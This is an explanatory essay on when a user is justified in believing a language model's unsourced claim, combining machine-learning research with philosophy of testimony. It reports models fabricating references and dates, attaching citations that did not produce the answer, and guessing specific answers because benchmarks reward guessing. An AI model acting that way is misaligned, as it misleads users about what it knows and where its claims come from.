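# What justifies trusting a language model's claim when it cites no independent evidence

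## What it means for a model's claim to lack independent evidence

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to generate text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them the factual questions they once typed into a search engine. The chatbots often answer with a name, a figure or a date and cite no source. The question of when it is reasonable to believe such an answer belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, though much of the evidence comes from machine learning research.

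Nobody has time to master every subject, so people have long taken most of what they know about history or medicine from others. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that as people come to rely on models for this shared knowledge, what justifies their trust matters a great deal.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. It correctly answers 1494 but cites no source. When she asks whether it is sure, it says yes. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses the same question to test whether models recognise when they need to look up a year. The easiest questions in the test include the first Moon landing, in 1969. The hardest include the Accord of Velmorath, which the researchers made up and entered in their own database under 1723. A model that gives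 a year for Velmorath without looking it up is guessing, but the user would see a four-digit year, just as she did with 1494.

She has the model's reply, a second reply saying the first is correct, and whatever she already knew about the period and about chatbots. Independent evidence would be something outside the model's output, such as a scan of the treaty, that would be less likely to turn up if the two crowns had signed in some other year. The second reply doesn't qualify because it comes from the same program, which might have given the same assurance about a wrong year if it had learned one. Archives in Seville and Lisbon hold copies of the treaty, but the claim still lacks independent evidence for her because nothing from those archives has reached her.

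### Three routes to an answer

Before release, a developer trains the model to predict the next word in passages of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next word more probable. Training on pages about the Treaty of Tordesillas, for example, makes the model more likely to date the treaty to 1494. The model does not keep those pages as files it can open. Parametric knowledge is researchers' term for information that a model holds in its parameters and can produce when asked. When a model answers from this knowledge, the user sees only the answer, with no record of the pages behind it.

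Many chatbots can also fetch documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the web or a private collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, next to the question. The user can open and read these passages, usually through links or numbered citations.

The model can also pass part of the work to another program by running a few lines of code or querying a database. Code can calculate which weekday 7 June 1494 fell on, but it can't calculate the year of a treaty. Either method leaves a log of the code or query and its result, which readers can see if the product shows it. Anyone can then rerun the code. A database lookup proves less, because the log shows only what the database holds. In the Velmorath test, for example, the lookup tool returns 1723 for an event that never happened.

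A model can draw on more than one of these routes for the same answer, so a link beside the answer does not show which route produced it. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) measured what drove correct answers when models were given statements from a user and a document. Across 54 pairings of model and dataset, parametric knowledge still accounted for 44.3% of the influence on average.

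### Why a model usually cannot name its source

Ordinary training does not link a fact to the document that stated it. It rewards the model for predicting text well, and "1494" is a good prediction after "Treaty of Tordesillas" whichever document the model learned it from. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) therefore predicts that training preserves the general patterns of people's writing more consistently than the identity of their sources.

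Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried to teach models to link facts to their sources. They further trained two small models on documents with the title appended to each. The models could then give the right title for a passage they had memorised word for word, but rarely for a fact that was reworded or pieced together from across a document. Extra training in both directions, from title to fact and from fact to title, raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. The models still had help that an ordinary chatbot lacks, because the software let them output only titles from the collection. They could therefore cite the wrong document but not invent one.

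Researchers with full access to the training data also have trouble tracing a model's answer to its source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on fictitious facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each one, and then tested methods for tracing an answer back. One established method recovered about 90% of the right documents when a single document stated each fact, and under 10% when fifty did. Changes to the scoring restored much of the lost performance, though in a controlled setting and with a small model. The date of Tordesillas appears on a great many pages in a real model's training data, and there may be no single page that its answer came from. At larger scale, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats calculating which training text caused an output as intractable, and instead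 retrieves text that resembles the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that traces outputs back to matching text in trillions of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A matching page may well state the date, but the match alone cannot establish that the model learned the date from that page.

If the user now asks where 1494 comes from, the model will probably name a source, but that answer is also generated text and can also be wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference in 69 biomedical passages. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. When a model named a real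 paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time, and the wrong lists typically had a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference in print and the prompt demanded full details.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that, without internet access, open models from 2026 cite far more than their 2025 predecessors, so their answers contain more fake references. It tentatively suggests that models learn to cite habitually when trained with search tools and continue to do so without them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found invented references even in answers from models that could search.

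A reference can also be real and support the claim without having played any part in producing it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by altering dates. For Tordesillas, this would mean changing 1494 to, say, 1524 in every passage the model receives and asking the question again. An answer of 1524 would come from the passages, and an answer of 1494 from training. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from training. The four larger models attached citations to these claims about as often as to the rest, and an automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at identifying them. The percentages rose when the researchers moved the dates further, and the largest model had only about 15 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how often leading chatbots do this.

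van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one of those six models. They copied internal values from a run with a relevant document into a run with an irrelevant one and watched whether a citation appeared. It depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name occurring in both the document and the question, and the process that placed the citation could run in parallel with the one that produced the answer. Rewarding models for correct answers does not seem to help. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, trained in this way, with the models they grew from. Eleven of twelve comparisons showed no detectable change in how often a citation was an afterthought, and the twelfth showed a rise.

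### Truth, justification and knowledge

Whether 1494 is the right year depends only on what happened at Tordesillas. Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose the chatbot gave the wrong year for nine of the last ten treaties the user checked, but she believes 1494 anyway because she likes the sound of it. Her belief is true but unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a similar example of a man who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and is right. A belief can also be justified but false, as when a misprint in a good encyclopedia misleads a reader.

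Knowledge requires at least truth and, on the traditional account, belief and justification as well. Most philosophers now think these three are not enough. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Similarly, if a model with a good record on dates gets one right only by chance, a user who believes it would have a justified true belief but not knowledge.

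A case from the philosopher Colin Radford is even closer to the chatbot's. In a history quiz, Albert answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the questions right, evidently because he once learned the facts. Radford held that Albert knows the date, though others disagree. Either way, someone can forget where a fact came from and still not be merely guessing, and we can tell by how often their answers are right.

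Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, such as her evidence. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. For them, a chatbot's good record could help justify a user's belief even if she didn't know about that record. An internalist would want her to have some evidence of it.

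### Testimony, reliability, fabrication and defeaters

Testimony is someone telling a hearer that something is so, which the hearer takes as a reason to believe it. Whether a chatbot's reply counts as testimony depends partly on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes C. A. J. Coady's account, on which the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes what a speaker intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey, and the second more easily includes a machine's output. Alternatively, a belief based on a chatbot's reply can be treated as instrument-based, like a belief formed by reading a thermometer. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues start from that comparison in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language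 models*, but note that chatbots, unlike thermometers, hold conversations, and that most users cannot inspect their data or workings.

Reliability is the share of a source's claims that are true, for a stated kind of claim and under stated conditions. These qualifications can change the figure. In the biomedical test, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of any model. But it declined to answer about half the time, and its fabrication rate when it did answer was 21.3%.

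A fabrication is a specific but false claim, name or reference that a model makes up, often called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also proved a lower bound on such errors. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If the sorting goes wrong in a share *m* of cases, the model generates errors at a rate of at least

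2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration, which they argue is small after initial training. A person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. With no pattern to learn from, *m* approaches one half and the error rate approaches 1. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

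Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. But "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing, and its guesses tend to be specific ("September 30" rather than some time in autumn). A model is fairly unlikely to make up the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas, which many pages repeat, but it could easily make up the date of a minor treaty that only one page mentions. The user can't tell from the reply which kind of treaty she has asked about.

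A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), the word "sugar" on a bowl justifies believing that it contains sugar, until the coffee tastes of salt. Some defeaters count against the claim itself, as a textbook that gave 1506 would. Others count against the source. Kelp's *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* describes a surface that looks red until one learns that a red light is shining on it. The surface may still be red, but looking at it can no longer establish that. Similarly, if a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, this counts against the model as a source, even if one of them is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* counts both the doubts a hearer has and those she ought to have given her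 evidence, so a user can't avoid defeaters by ignoring them.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

Even if the claim is true and this user is justified in believing it, whether she should act on it also depends on what she would lose if it were wrong. Let *p* be the probability that 1494 is right, *b* what she gains by acting if it is, and *c* what she loses if it is not. Acting beats doing nothing when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, *c* is zero, so she may as well write 1494 down whether she believes it or not. If she is having the year cut into a stone monument, and would lose fifty times as much from an error as she would gain by going ahead today, she needs *p* above 98%, and she could reasonably believe the year is right with less confidence than that.

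Some philosophers think the stakes also affect whether a person knows something. In Jason Stanley's example, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. When little depends on it, she says she knows it will be open tomorrow. When she has a bill due and almost nothing in her account, she says she does not know, though her evidence is the same. Stanley concludes that it is harder to know something when more depends on it. Critics such as Jessica Brown and Mikkel Gerken reply that traditional views of knowledge can account for such cases. On either view, the user with the monument should check the claim before the mason starts.

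When a model answers only "1494", one possible ground for believing it is default trust in what one is told. Non-reductionists allow such trust unless the hearer has a reason to doubt the claim or the speaker, while reductionists require evidence that the speaker is reliable. Other possible grounds are a speaker who takes responsibility for the claim, a record of reliability, the model's own confidence, agreement among models, web sources (some of which models wrote), download counts, records of origin, and direct tests of the claim.

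## Whether a hearer may believe by default or needs evidence about the source

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a hearer may take someone's word without evidence that the speaker is reliable. David Hume thought the hearer needs such evidence, and philosophers who follow him are called reductionists. Thomas Reid thought she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to, and his successors are called non-reductionists. Both men had human speakers in mind, and their arguments rely on facts about people that may not hold for a language model.

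### Hume, Fricker and the demand for evidence

Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) treats belief in testimony as an inference from experience. We expect a witness's report to match the facts because past reports usually have. When some reports have proved true and others false, we subtract the smaller number from the larger and believe in proportion to the difference. If a neighbour has been right about the weather 90 times and wrong 10 times, the difference of 80 cases supports her next forecast.

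Reductionism is named for the idea that justification by testimony reduces to justification by perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view requires a hearer to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no unanswered reason to doubt the testimony.

Global reductionists look for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says he has a puppy, they reason that he probably does, because people mostly say true things. In 1992 C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has checked enough testimony to know that people mostly say true things. A hearer would have to confirm a great many facts of history, medicine and biology herself, and nobody has time to do that. She can't leave the checking to others either, because if she relies on Bill to confirm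 what Alice said, she needs someone to confirm that Bill is reliable, and the checking either becomes circular or never ends. Global reductionism therefore seems to imply that hardly anyone is justified in believing what others tell them.

Local reductionists reply that the hearer needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion. She can check what her friend says about his puppy by visiting him, and after a few such checks she knows that he tells the truth about pets. Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known defender of this view, also thinks that "testimony in general" is too mixed a category for its overall reliability to be useful. For example, someone's friends may be excellent sources on their own taste in music but poor ones on politics.

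In a 1994 paper, Fricker argued that a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent. A speaker is sincere if she believes what she says, and competent if what she says would be true if she said it sincerely. The hearer assesses both by looking for the best explanation of why she made the claim. If a friend says she saw a flying saucer, the hearer considers whether she is joking, has lost her mind or really saw one. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation implies that she is both sincere and competent.

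Critics answer that this is still too demanding. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies that the setting itself gives her evidence. Small children are a harder case for the reductionist, because a three-year-old has no record of how often her parents have been right. Fricker exempts small children but keeps the requirement for adults.

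Coady's objection also applies when the source is a chatbot. Suppose a user tests a chatbot's accuracy on treaty dates by comparing twenty of its answers with an encyclopedia, which is itself testimony. She can check a recipe by cooking it or a bus time by waiting at the stop, but she can't observe the signing of a treaty in 1494. A reductionist could reply that she already has reason to trust encyclopedias, because they have been right about the things she could check and she knows something about how publishers produce them. If so, she can use one to test the chatbot. But she can't apply her experience of people's honesty to the chatbot, because a program that predicts text might produce true sentences far more or far less often than people do.

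In the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) applies Fricker's test to models and concludes that they fail it, because a user cannot judge a model's tone or body language, or ask what it would gain by lying. DuVall adds that models always give an answer, so a user learns little from getting one. This last point no longer holds for every model, since Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to answer in the biomedical reference test.

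Fricker's test may also work without those cues, because the hearer needs an explanation of the message. If a model gives 1494 as the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, the likely explanation is that many pages give that year and training made it the probable continuation. The year is then probably right, whether or not the model is sincere. If the model gives an obscure person's birthday, a likely explanation is that it has produced a plausible date. DuVall also argues that a model can count as a credible expert because it meets eight of eleven criteria, including a good track record and the approval of other experts. But a local reductionist who knew of that track record would have the kind of positive reason she requires. DuVall acknowledges the tension between the two conclusions and suggests that people may care how a source arrives at its answers as well as how often it is right.

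### Reid and the right to believe

Reid appealed to human nature to justify believing what people tell us. He held that people naturally tend to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and to believe others, which he called the principle of credulity. They also have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. He compared testimony with perception. People believe what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, and whatever justifies them in doing so has a counterpart when they listen to others.

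Coady's objection to Hume also supports Reid's view. People learn most of what they know about history and biology from others. If they could never have done the checking that reductionists demand, something else must justify their beliefs.

Reductionists answer that such a rule would license gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens. It is written in what looks like English and describes hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt it, but she has no idea whether the aliens use these words as we do, or whether they were keeping a diary or writing a story. Many philosophers think it would be irrational for her to believe it. Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require the hearer to stay alert for signs that the testimony is unreliable.

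A chatbot's user is better off than the finder of the notebook, since she knows the language and has probably used the program before. But Reid paired his principle of credulity with a principle of veracity, so her right to rely on her credulity depends on whether something about the chatbot serves the same function as a human speaker's tendency to tell the truth.

### Burge's argument from intelligibility

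The American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to justify default trust without appealing to human nature. In "Content Preservation" (1993), he defended the Acceptance Principle, that a person is entitled to accept what she understands someone to present as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham's "Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony" (2016) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

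1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, because producing one normally takes beliefs, intentions and dealings with the world.
2. A rational source has mostly true beliefs in normal conditions, since it perceives, remembers, reasons and corrects its mistakes. It also does not make assertions on matters about which it is not competent.
3. A rational source is normally sincere. Lying may serve the speaker's interests, but one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, and a liar acts against it. Without special signs, the hearer may presume that the speaker is not doing this.
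4. An intelligible message is therefore a sign of truth, though other evidence can outweigh it.

The argument doesn't depend on the speaker being human, and Graham notes that it would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob. Burge later withdrew some bolder claims from the same paper. According to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Burge had held that some beliefs acquired from other people get none of their justification from the senses, but he had given this up by 2011. He kept the Acceptance Principle and the argument from reason.

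Burge's argument starts by inferring a rational source from intelligible text, and that step is disputed when the source is a language model. Intelligible text used to come almost always from a person, but now it may also come from a program trained to predict words. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have minds and perform speech acts, in which case Burge's argument could still apply. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Graham examined their case, and Yunlong Cao argued instead that a program's algorithm is the best explanation of its output, so there is no need to suppose a mind as well. If Cao is right, a user who knows that she is reading a chatbot's reply can't use Burge's argument to infer a rational source behind it.

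She might instead treat the people who wrote the training text as the rational source. Ted Mark proposed something close to this at the same conference. On his account, a model at its best reports what some authority would say, much as a secretary might pass on a doctor's view. The user is justified if the authority exists and has said it, the model reports it reliably, and she is justified in believing that it does. The last condition brings back the reductionist's demand for evidence about the source. Also, when the model has made up a birthday, there is no authority whose view it could be passing on.

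Burge's argument is weakest for language models at the step about competence. A rational person who never learned a colleague's birthday will say so when asked, but models often guess a date, which Kalai and colleagues blamed on benchmarks. A model's answer is therefore weaker evidence of competence than a rational speaker's would be.

On the sincerity step, *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) discusses Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that a machine cannot be insincere, because if its output departs from the internal state that normally produces it, the machine has broken down. It follows only that a machine's statements will be true if someone designed it to produce true statements and it is working properly. Being unable to lie therefore doesn't by itself make a machine a better source than a person. A program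 designed to produce likely text can make up a birthday without lying or breaking down.

### Whether training gives a model the right function

Peter Graham, who gave this reconstruction of Burge, is himself a non-reductionist and, like Burge, connects entitlement to function. A hearer has a capacity for understanding what people say and accepting it, and the function of this capacity is to produce true beliefs. She is entitled to a belief it produces if the capacity is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions. Normal conditions are the ones that shaped the capacity, both as language evolved and as she learned to talk in childhood, whether or not they are common today.

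For today's adults, those conditions were conversations with people, so a conversation with a chatbot falls outside them. But on Burge's view, a hearer keeps her entitlement outside normal conditions as long as she has no reason to think she has left them. Someone who mistakes a company's chatbot for a human employee could therefore be entitled to believe what it tells her, while someone who knows it is a chatbot would have a reason to wonder whether the conditions are normal. For a child who learns to talk partly with chatbots, they could become part of her normal conditions, and her entitlement would then depend on whether they had been reliable.

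The capacity is only reliable if what it takes in is mostly true, so it matters whether a model has the function of stating truths. On Graham's account, a thing has a function if it has produced an effect that helps explain why the thing is there. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helps explain why animals have hearts. By this standard, a model that has had only its initial training has the function of predicting text. Many of its statements are true because much of its training text is true, but the training would have reinforced a popular myth as readily as a fact.

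Later training can bring the model closer to what Williams required. When developers reward correct answers, the model ends up with some of its parameters *because* they led to correct answers. Stating truths then seems to be one of the model's functions, at least on the kinds of question the developers had answers to.

But something can have a function and perform it badly, as Graham argues in an objection to Burge. A rabbit's alarm, one of his examples, has the function of detecting danger, though it may go off more often when there is no danger than when there is. That is good enough for the rabbit, because running needlessly does it little harm, while ignoring a fox could kill it. Similarly, a model tuned on tests that don't penalize wrong answers could have the function of answering correctly and still be wrong about most obscure birthdays. Someone has to check its record to know whether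 it is reliable, and about what.

### Coliva's hinge trust

In *Hinge trust*, Annalisa Coliva (2025) starts from the view that trust comes before any judgement of reliability. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, notes on what people take for granted when they inquire into anything. Wittgenstein compared these assumptions to hinges, writing, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." One of his examples is that the earth has existed for a long time. A historian doesn't test this before dating a document, because the dating presupposes it.

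Hinge trust is a stance of unquestioning reliance. Coliva argues that a child has to take this stance towards adults before she can learn a language or any method of checking what they say, so the stance can't result from checking. We take it towards objects and textbooks as well as people. In testimony, the hearer takes for granted that the speaker is sincere and knowledgeable. The hearer has no evidence for this assumption and, in Coliva's view, needs none. The assumption and the speaker's statement together justify the hearer in believing what was said, provided there are no defeaters.

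Hinge trust does not require goodwill or a promise from the trusted party, so it applies to machines more easily than theories that model all trust on friendship do. *Hinges and AI* (Coliva, 2026) extends it to AI and distinguishes people's trust in AI from whether AI is trustworthy. Hinge trust may well describe someone who asks a chatbot for the year of an event and writes down the answer without a thought, but it leaves open whether she should.

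A person can also trust a chatbot without being justified in believing what it says. The justification depends on assuming that a speaker is sincere and knowledgeable, and it is doubtful that a model is either. The argument that trust must come first is about people who cannot yet check anything. An adult who opens a chatbot already has a language, a library card and some idea of how to look up a date. She could still inquire into whatever she liked if she refused to trust chatbots, but not if she refused to trust anyone.

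Coliva defends trust only within limits. She thinks it is reasonable to stop trusting an expert who gives wrong information on her own subject in normal conditions, and prudent to check a babysitter's references before relying on her. She defines gullibility as ignoring or playing down signs that a source is untrustworthy. By that definition, a user is gullible if they have seen a chatbot invent three birthdays for the same person and still believe the fourth one it gives.

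### What a user who knows about fabrication may believe

Many chatbot users have heard that chatbots sometimes make things up, and that the made-up answers read as well as the others. This is a possible defeater, and like the red light in Kelp's example, it counts against the source rather than the claim. If it applies to the answer a user is reading, even a non-reductionist will say she has lost her default right to believe it. To regain that right, she needs a reason to think this particular answer isn't made up, and a reductionist would have required much the same from the start.

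The two camps still disagree about a newcomer who has never heard that chatbots fabricate claims. A reductionist would say that she isn't justified in believing the chatbot. A non-reductionist could say that she is, if the chatbot counts as a speaker to whom the default applies. Cummins (2026) points out in *Can Machines Testify?* that theories about when testimony justifies belief don't cover a model's output at all if that output can't be testimony. Newcomers are becoming rare, and one who ignored a notice under the text box that the chatbot may make mistakes would have a defeater she ought to have noticed.

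It is harder to say how much of a model's output the defeater covers. For DuVall, it may cover everything, because users might never want to trust a process that chooses probable words one after another. But a description of a process does not show how often its results are right. Few people could tell whether a watch runs slow from a description of how its quartz crystal vibrates. The same word-by-word process gives 1969 for the first Moon landing and may also give a year for the imaginary Accord of Velmorath, and only the second answer is a reason for distrust.

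On a narrower view, knowing that models fabricate defeats trust only in the kinds of claim they tend to fabricate, chiefly specific facts that few pages record. Coliva similarly argues that if our eyesight fails in a dark room, that is no reason to distrust it in daylight. But anyone can see when a room is dark, while a chatbot's answer looks the same whether or not the fact is well documented, so the user has to estimate that from her question.

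Her own skill at this judgement therefore affects how much she can rely on the model. Suppose it is right about a share *a* of well-documented facts and a share *b* of obscure ones, and that a share *m* of the facts she takes to be well documented are really obscure. The share of correct answers among those she decides to trust is then

(1 − *m*)*a* + *mb*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 99% and *b* is 30%. If she misjudges one fact in twenty, about 96% of the answers she trusts will be right. If she misjudges three in ten, only 78% will be, even though the model is the same. The formula assumes that the facts she misjudges are as hard for the model as other obscure ones. That may be too pessimistic, since a fact that sounds familiar is perhaps more likely to have been written about.

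Both views would let a hearer believe some everyday claims. Suppose a cook who has just moved to Denver asks a chatbot what temperature water boils at there, and it answers about 95 °C. A local reductionist would want evidence about this source on this kind of question. The cook has some if the chatbot's kitchen advice has usually worked when she tried it, and she can expect a fact like this to be in many cookbooks and guides. A non-reductionist would start by presuming that she may believe the answer, and would conclude that knowing chatbots sometimes fabricate answers gives her little reason to doubt such a widely published fact.

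Now suppose she asks for the birthday of a local historian who once wrote a pamphlet on Tordesillas, and the chatbot says 12 March. Its record on cooking questions is no evidence about birthdays, just as Fricker would not trust a friend on politics just because he is right about music. So the reductionist finds no positive reason to believe the answer. The non-reductionist finds a strong defeater, because a birthday that appears on at most one page is the sort of fact that models make up. If the model is picking a date at random, it has about one chance in 365 of being right. On both views, she would be unjustified in believing the answer even if the historian was born on 12 March.

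A minor treaty between two well-known kingdoms is a harder case. It might have a long encyclopedia article or a single line in an old catalogue, and the user may not know which. A reductionist would say she isn't yet justified in believing the date. A non-reductionist has to decide whether a defeater that *may* apply is enough to suspend the default of believing it. If the model has a poor record on such treaties, it probably is, because almost the only reason left to believe the date is that the model gave it.

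## Whether trust needs a speaker who answers for the claim

If a man tells a friend the wrong date, she can complain to him, and he owes her an explanation. Some philosophers think this responsibility is part of what justified her in believing him. If they are right, a chatbot's user may lack part of that justification, even if the chatbot is right as often as he is.

### The assurance view

On the assurance view, a hearer's justification comes at least partly from the speaker's guarantee that what she says is true. Moran (2005) argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that this guarantee is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that its owner was there whether or not he meant to leave it. A speaker's assurance, however, supports a claim only because she intends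 it to, and for Moran it does so because she openly takes responsibility for the claim's truth.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, starts from J. L. Austin's comparison between telling and promising. A promise entitles other people to rely on it, and Hinchman thinks telling does too. Suppose a man needs to know the time and a woman tells him it is noon. If he doesn't take this as any reason to believe it is noon, he slights her. He wouldn't be slighting her if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he doubted her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post.

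Hinchman concludes that telling is an invitation to trust. In telling, a speaker asserts a claim to entitle the hearer to believe it, and she intends that entitlement to come from his recognising her aim. She has told him the claim when he recognises both intentions. A defeater can still remove the entitlement. In return for his trust, she takes on part of the responsibility for his belief. If someone challenges him, he can ask her for a reason, and if she has none he can blame her for misleading him.

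A user who ignores a date given by a chatbot doesn't insult anyone. If she asks for a reason to believe the date, the chatbot will usually generate one, but the reason may be as made-up as the date. If she complains about that, the chatbot will probably generate an apology in the same way.

### Responsibility without reliability

A speaker can take full responsibility for a claim without having any idea whether it is true. For example, a man might vouch for every racing tip he gives his friends and apologise sincerely when the horse loses, even though only one in ten of his picks wins. His willingness to answer for the tips doesn't make them more reliable.

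*The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* (Kallestrup 2020) presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If an assurance gives a reason for belief by itself, then an unreliable speaker and an unreliable hearer could create reasons just by trusting each other. If it gives a reason only when the speaker is reliable, the assurance seems to add nothing to her reliability. Kallestrup responds by distinguishing reasons that make a belief reasonable, which an assurance can give, from reasons that make it probable, which a speaker's reliability can give. A belief can have either kind without the other. This distinction may save the assurance view, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how likely a date is to be right before a mason cuts it into stone.

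In Jennifer Lackey's objection, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn eavesdrops. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave an assurance only to you, but Evelyn's belief seems no less justified than yours. A defender of the view could reply that only you may complain if the shop is closed, but that right concerns what your friend owes you and has no bearing on whether the shop is open.

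The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Hinchman's kind of telling requires the hearer to recognise the speaker's intentions about his own state of mind. Children usually can't do this until they are five or six, yet they learn a great deal from their parents before then.

Responsibility can still affect how likely a claim is to be true, because a speaker who expects to face consequences for her mistakes has a motive to check. Her assurance is then ordinary evidence, like a fingerprint, and an eavesdropper can use it too.

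### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply a similar idea to machines, using the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion.

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one has to answer. The speaker commits herself to defending the claim with reasons.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. Machines therefore can't assert anything, so they can't give testimony.
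4. Words that nobody answers for can't justify a belief or an action.
5. A machine's output can therefore justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Brandom supports the first premise by arguing that a claim commits the speaker to other claims and to actions. Someone who says a thing is made of copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't think to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the words without understanding what they commit a speaker to.

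Sparrow and Flenady support the second premise with an argument about remorse and punishment. We can tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face and tone of voice, and they doubt that it would make sense to attribute remorse to something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit this is controversial, but their argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not responsible agents, which most writers on the ethics of AI accept for various reasons.

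They think people rarely notice the gap because someone has usually already vouched for the machine. A nurse who reads a thermometer, for example, relies on the people who made and tested it.

The fourth premise is harder to defend, and one of Brandom's own examples shows why. He imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing and answers for nothing, but Brandom allows that anyone who knows how reliable it is can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady say much the same about a person who watches a machine's outputs over time and concludes that they are reliable. They add that she is then the one responsible for the belief. She is, but the record she observed justifies her belief, and it would do so even if nobody ever asked her to answer for it. The argument therefore seems to establish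 who must defend a disputed claim, but it does not establish that a machine's output is worthless as evidence until a person vouches for it.

### Where the opponents disagree

Some philosophers deny that an assertion needs a speaker who answers for it. In a 2020 paper, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker. The message has the same function, and passengers learn the gate number in the same way. Cappelen and Dever also think chatbots can perform speech acts.

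Others agree that machines can't assert but think their outputs can still be useful. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion requires a speaker to respect her partner in the conversation by taking his goal into account and trying to get things right for him. We owe respect in return to anyone who respects us in this way. Almotahari thinks we owe present-day models no such respect, and concludes that they don't respect us in this way and so can't make assertions. But Almotahari suggests that people might still get knowledge from a model as they do from a reliable clock, which indicates the time without telling it to anybody. Elizabeth Fricker similarly calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but thinks a passenger who finds out that a machine is speaking still has her basis for believing the train times.

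In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for a system to be able to assert. It must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. The second condition comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice in which people who break the rules face consequences.

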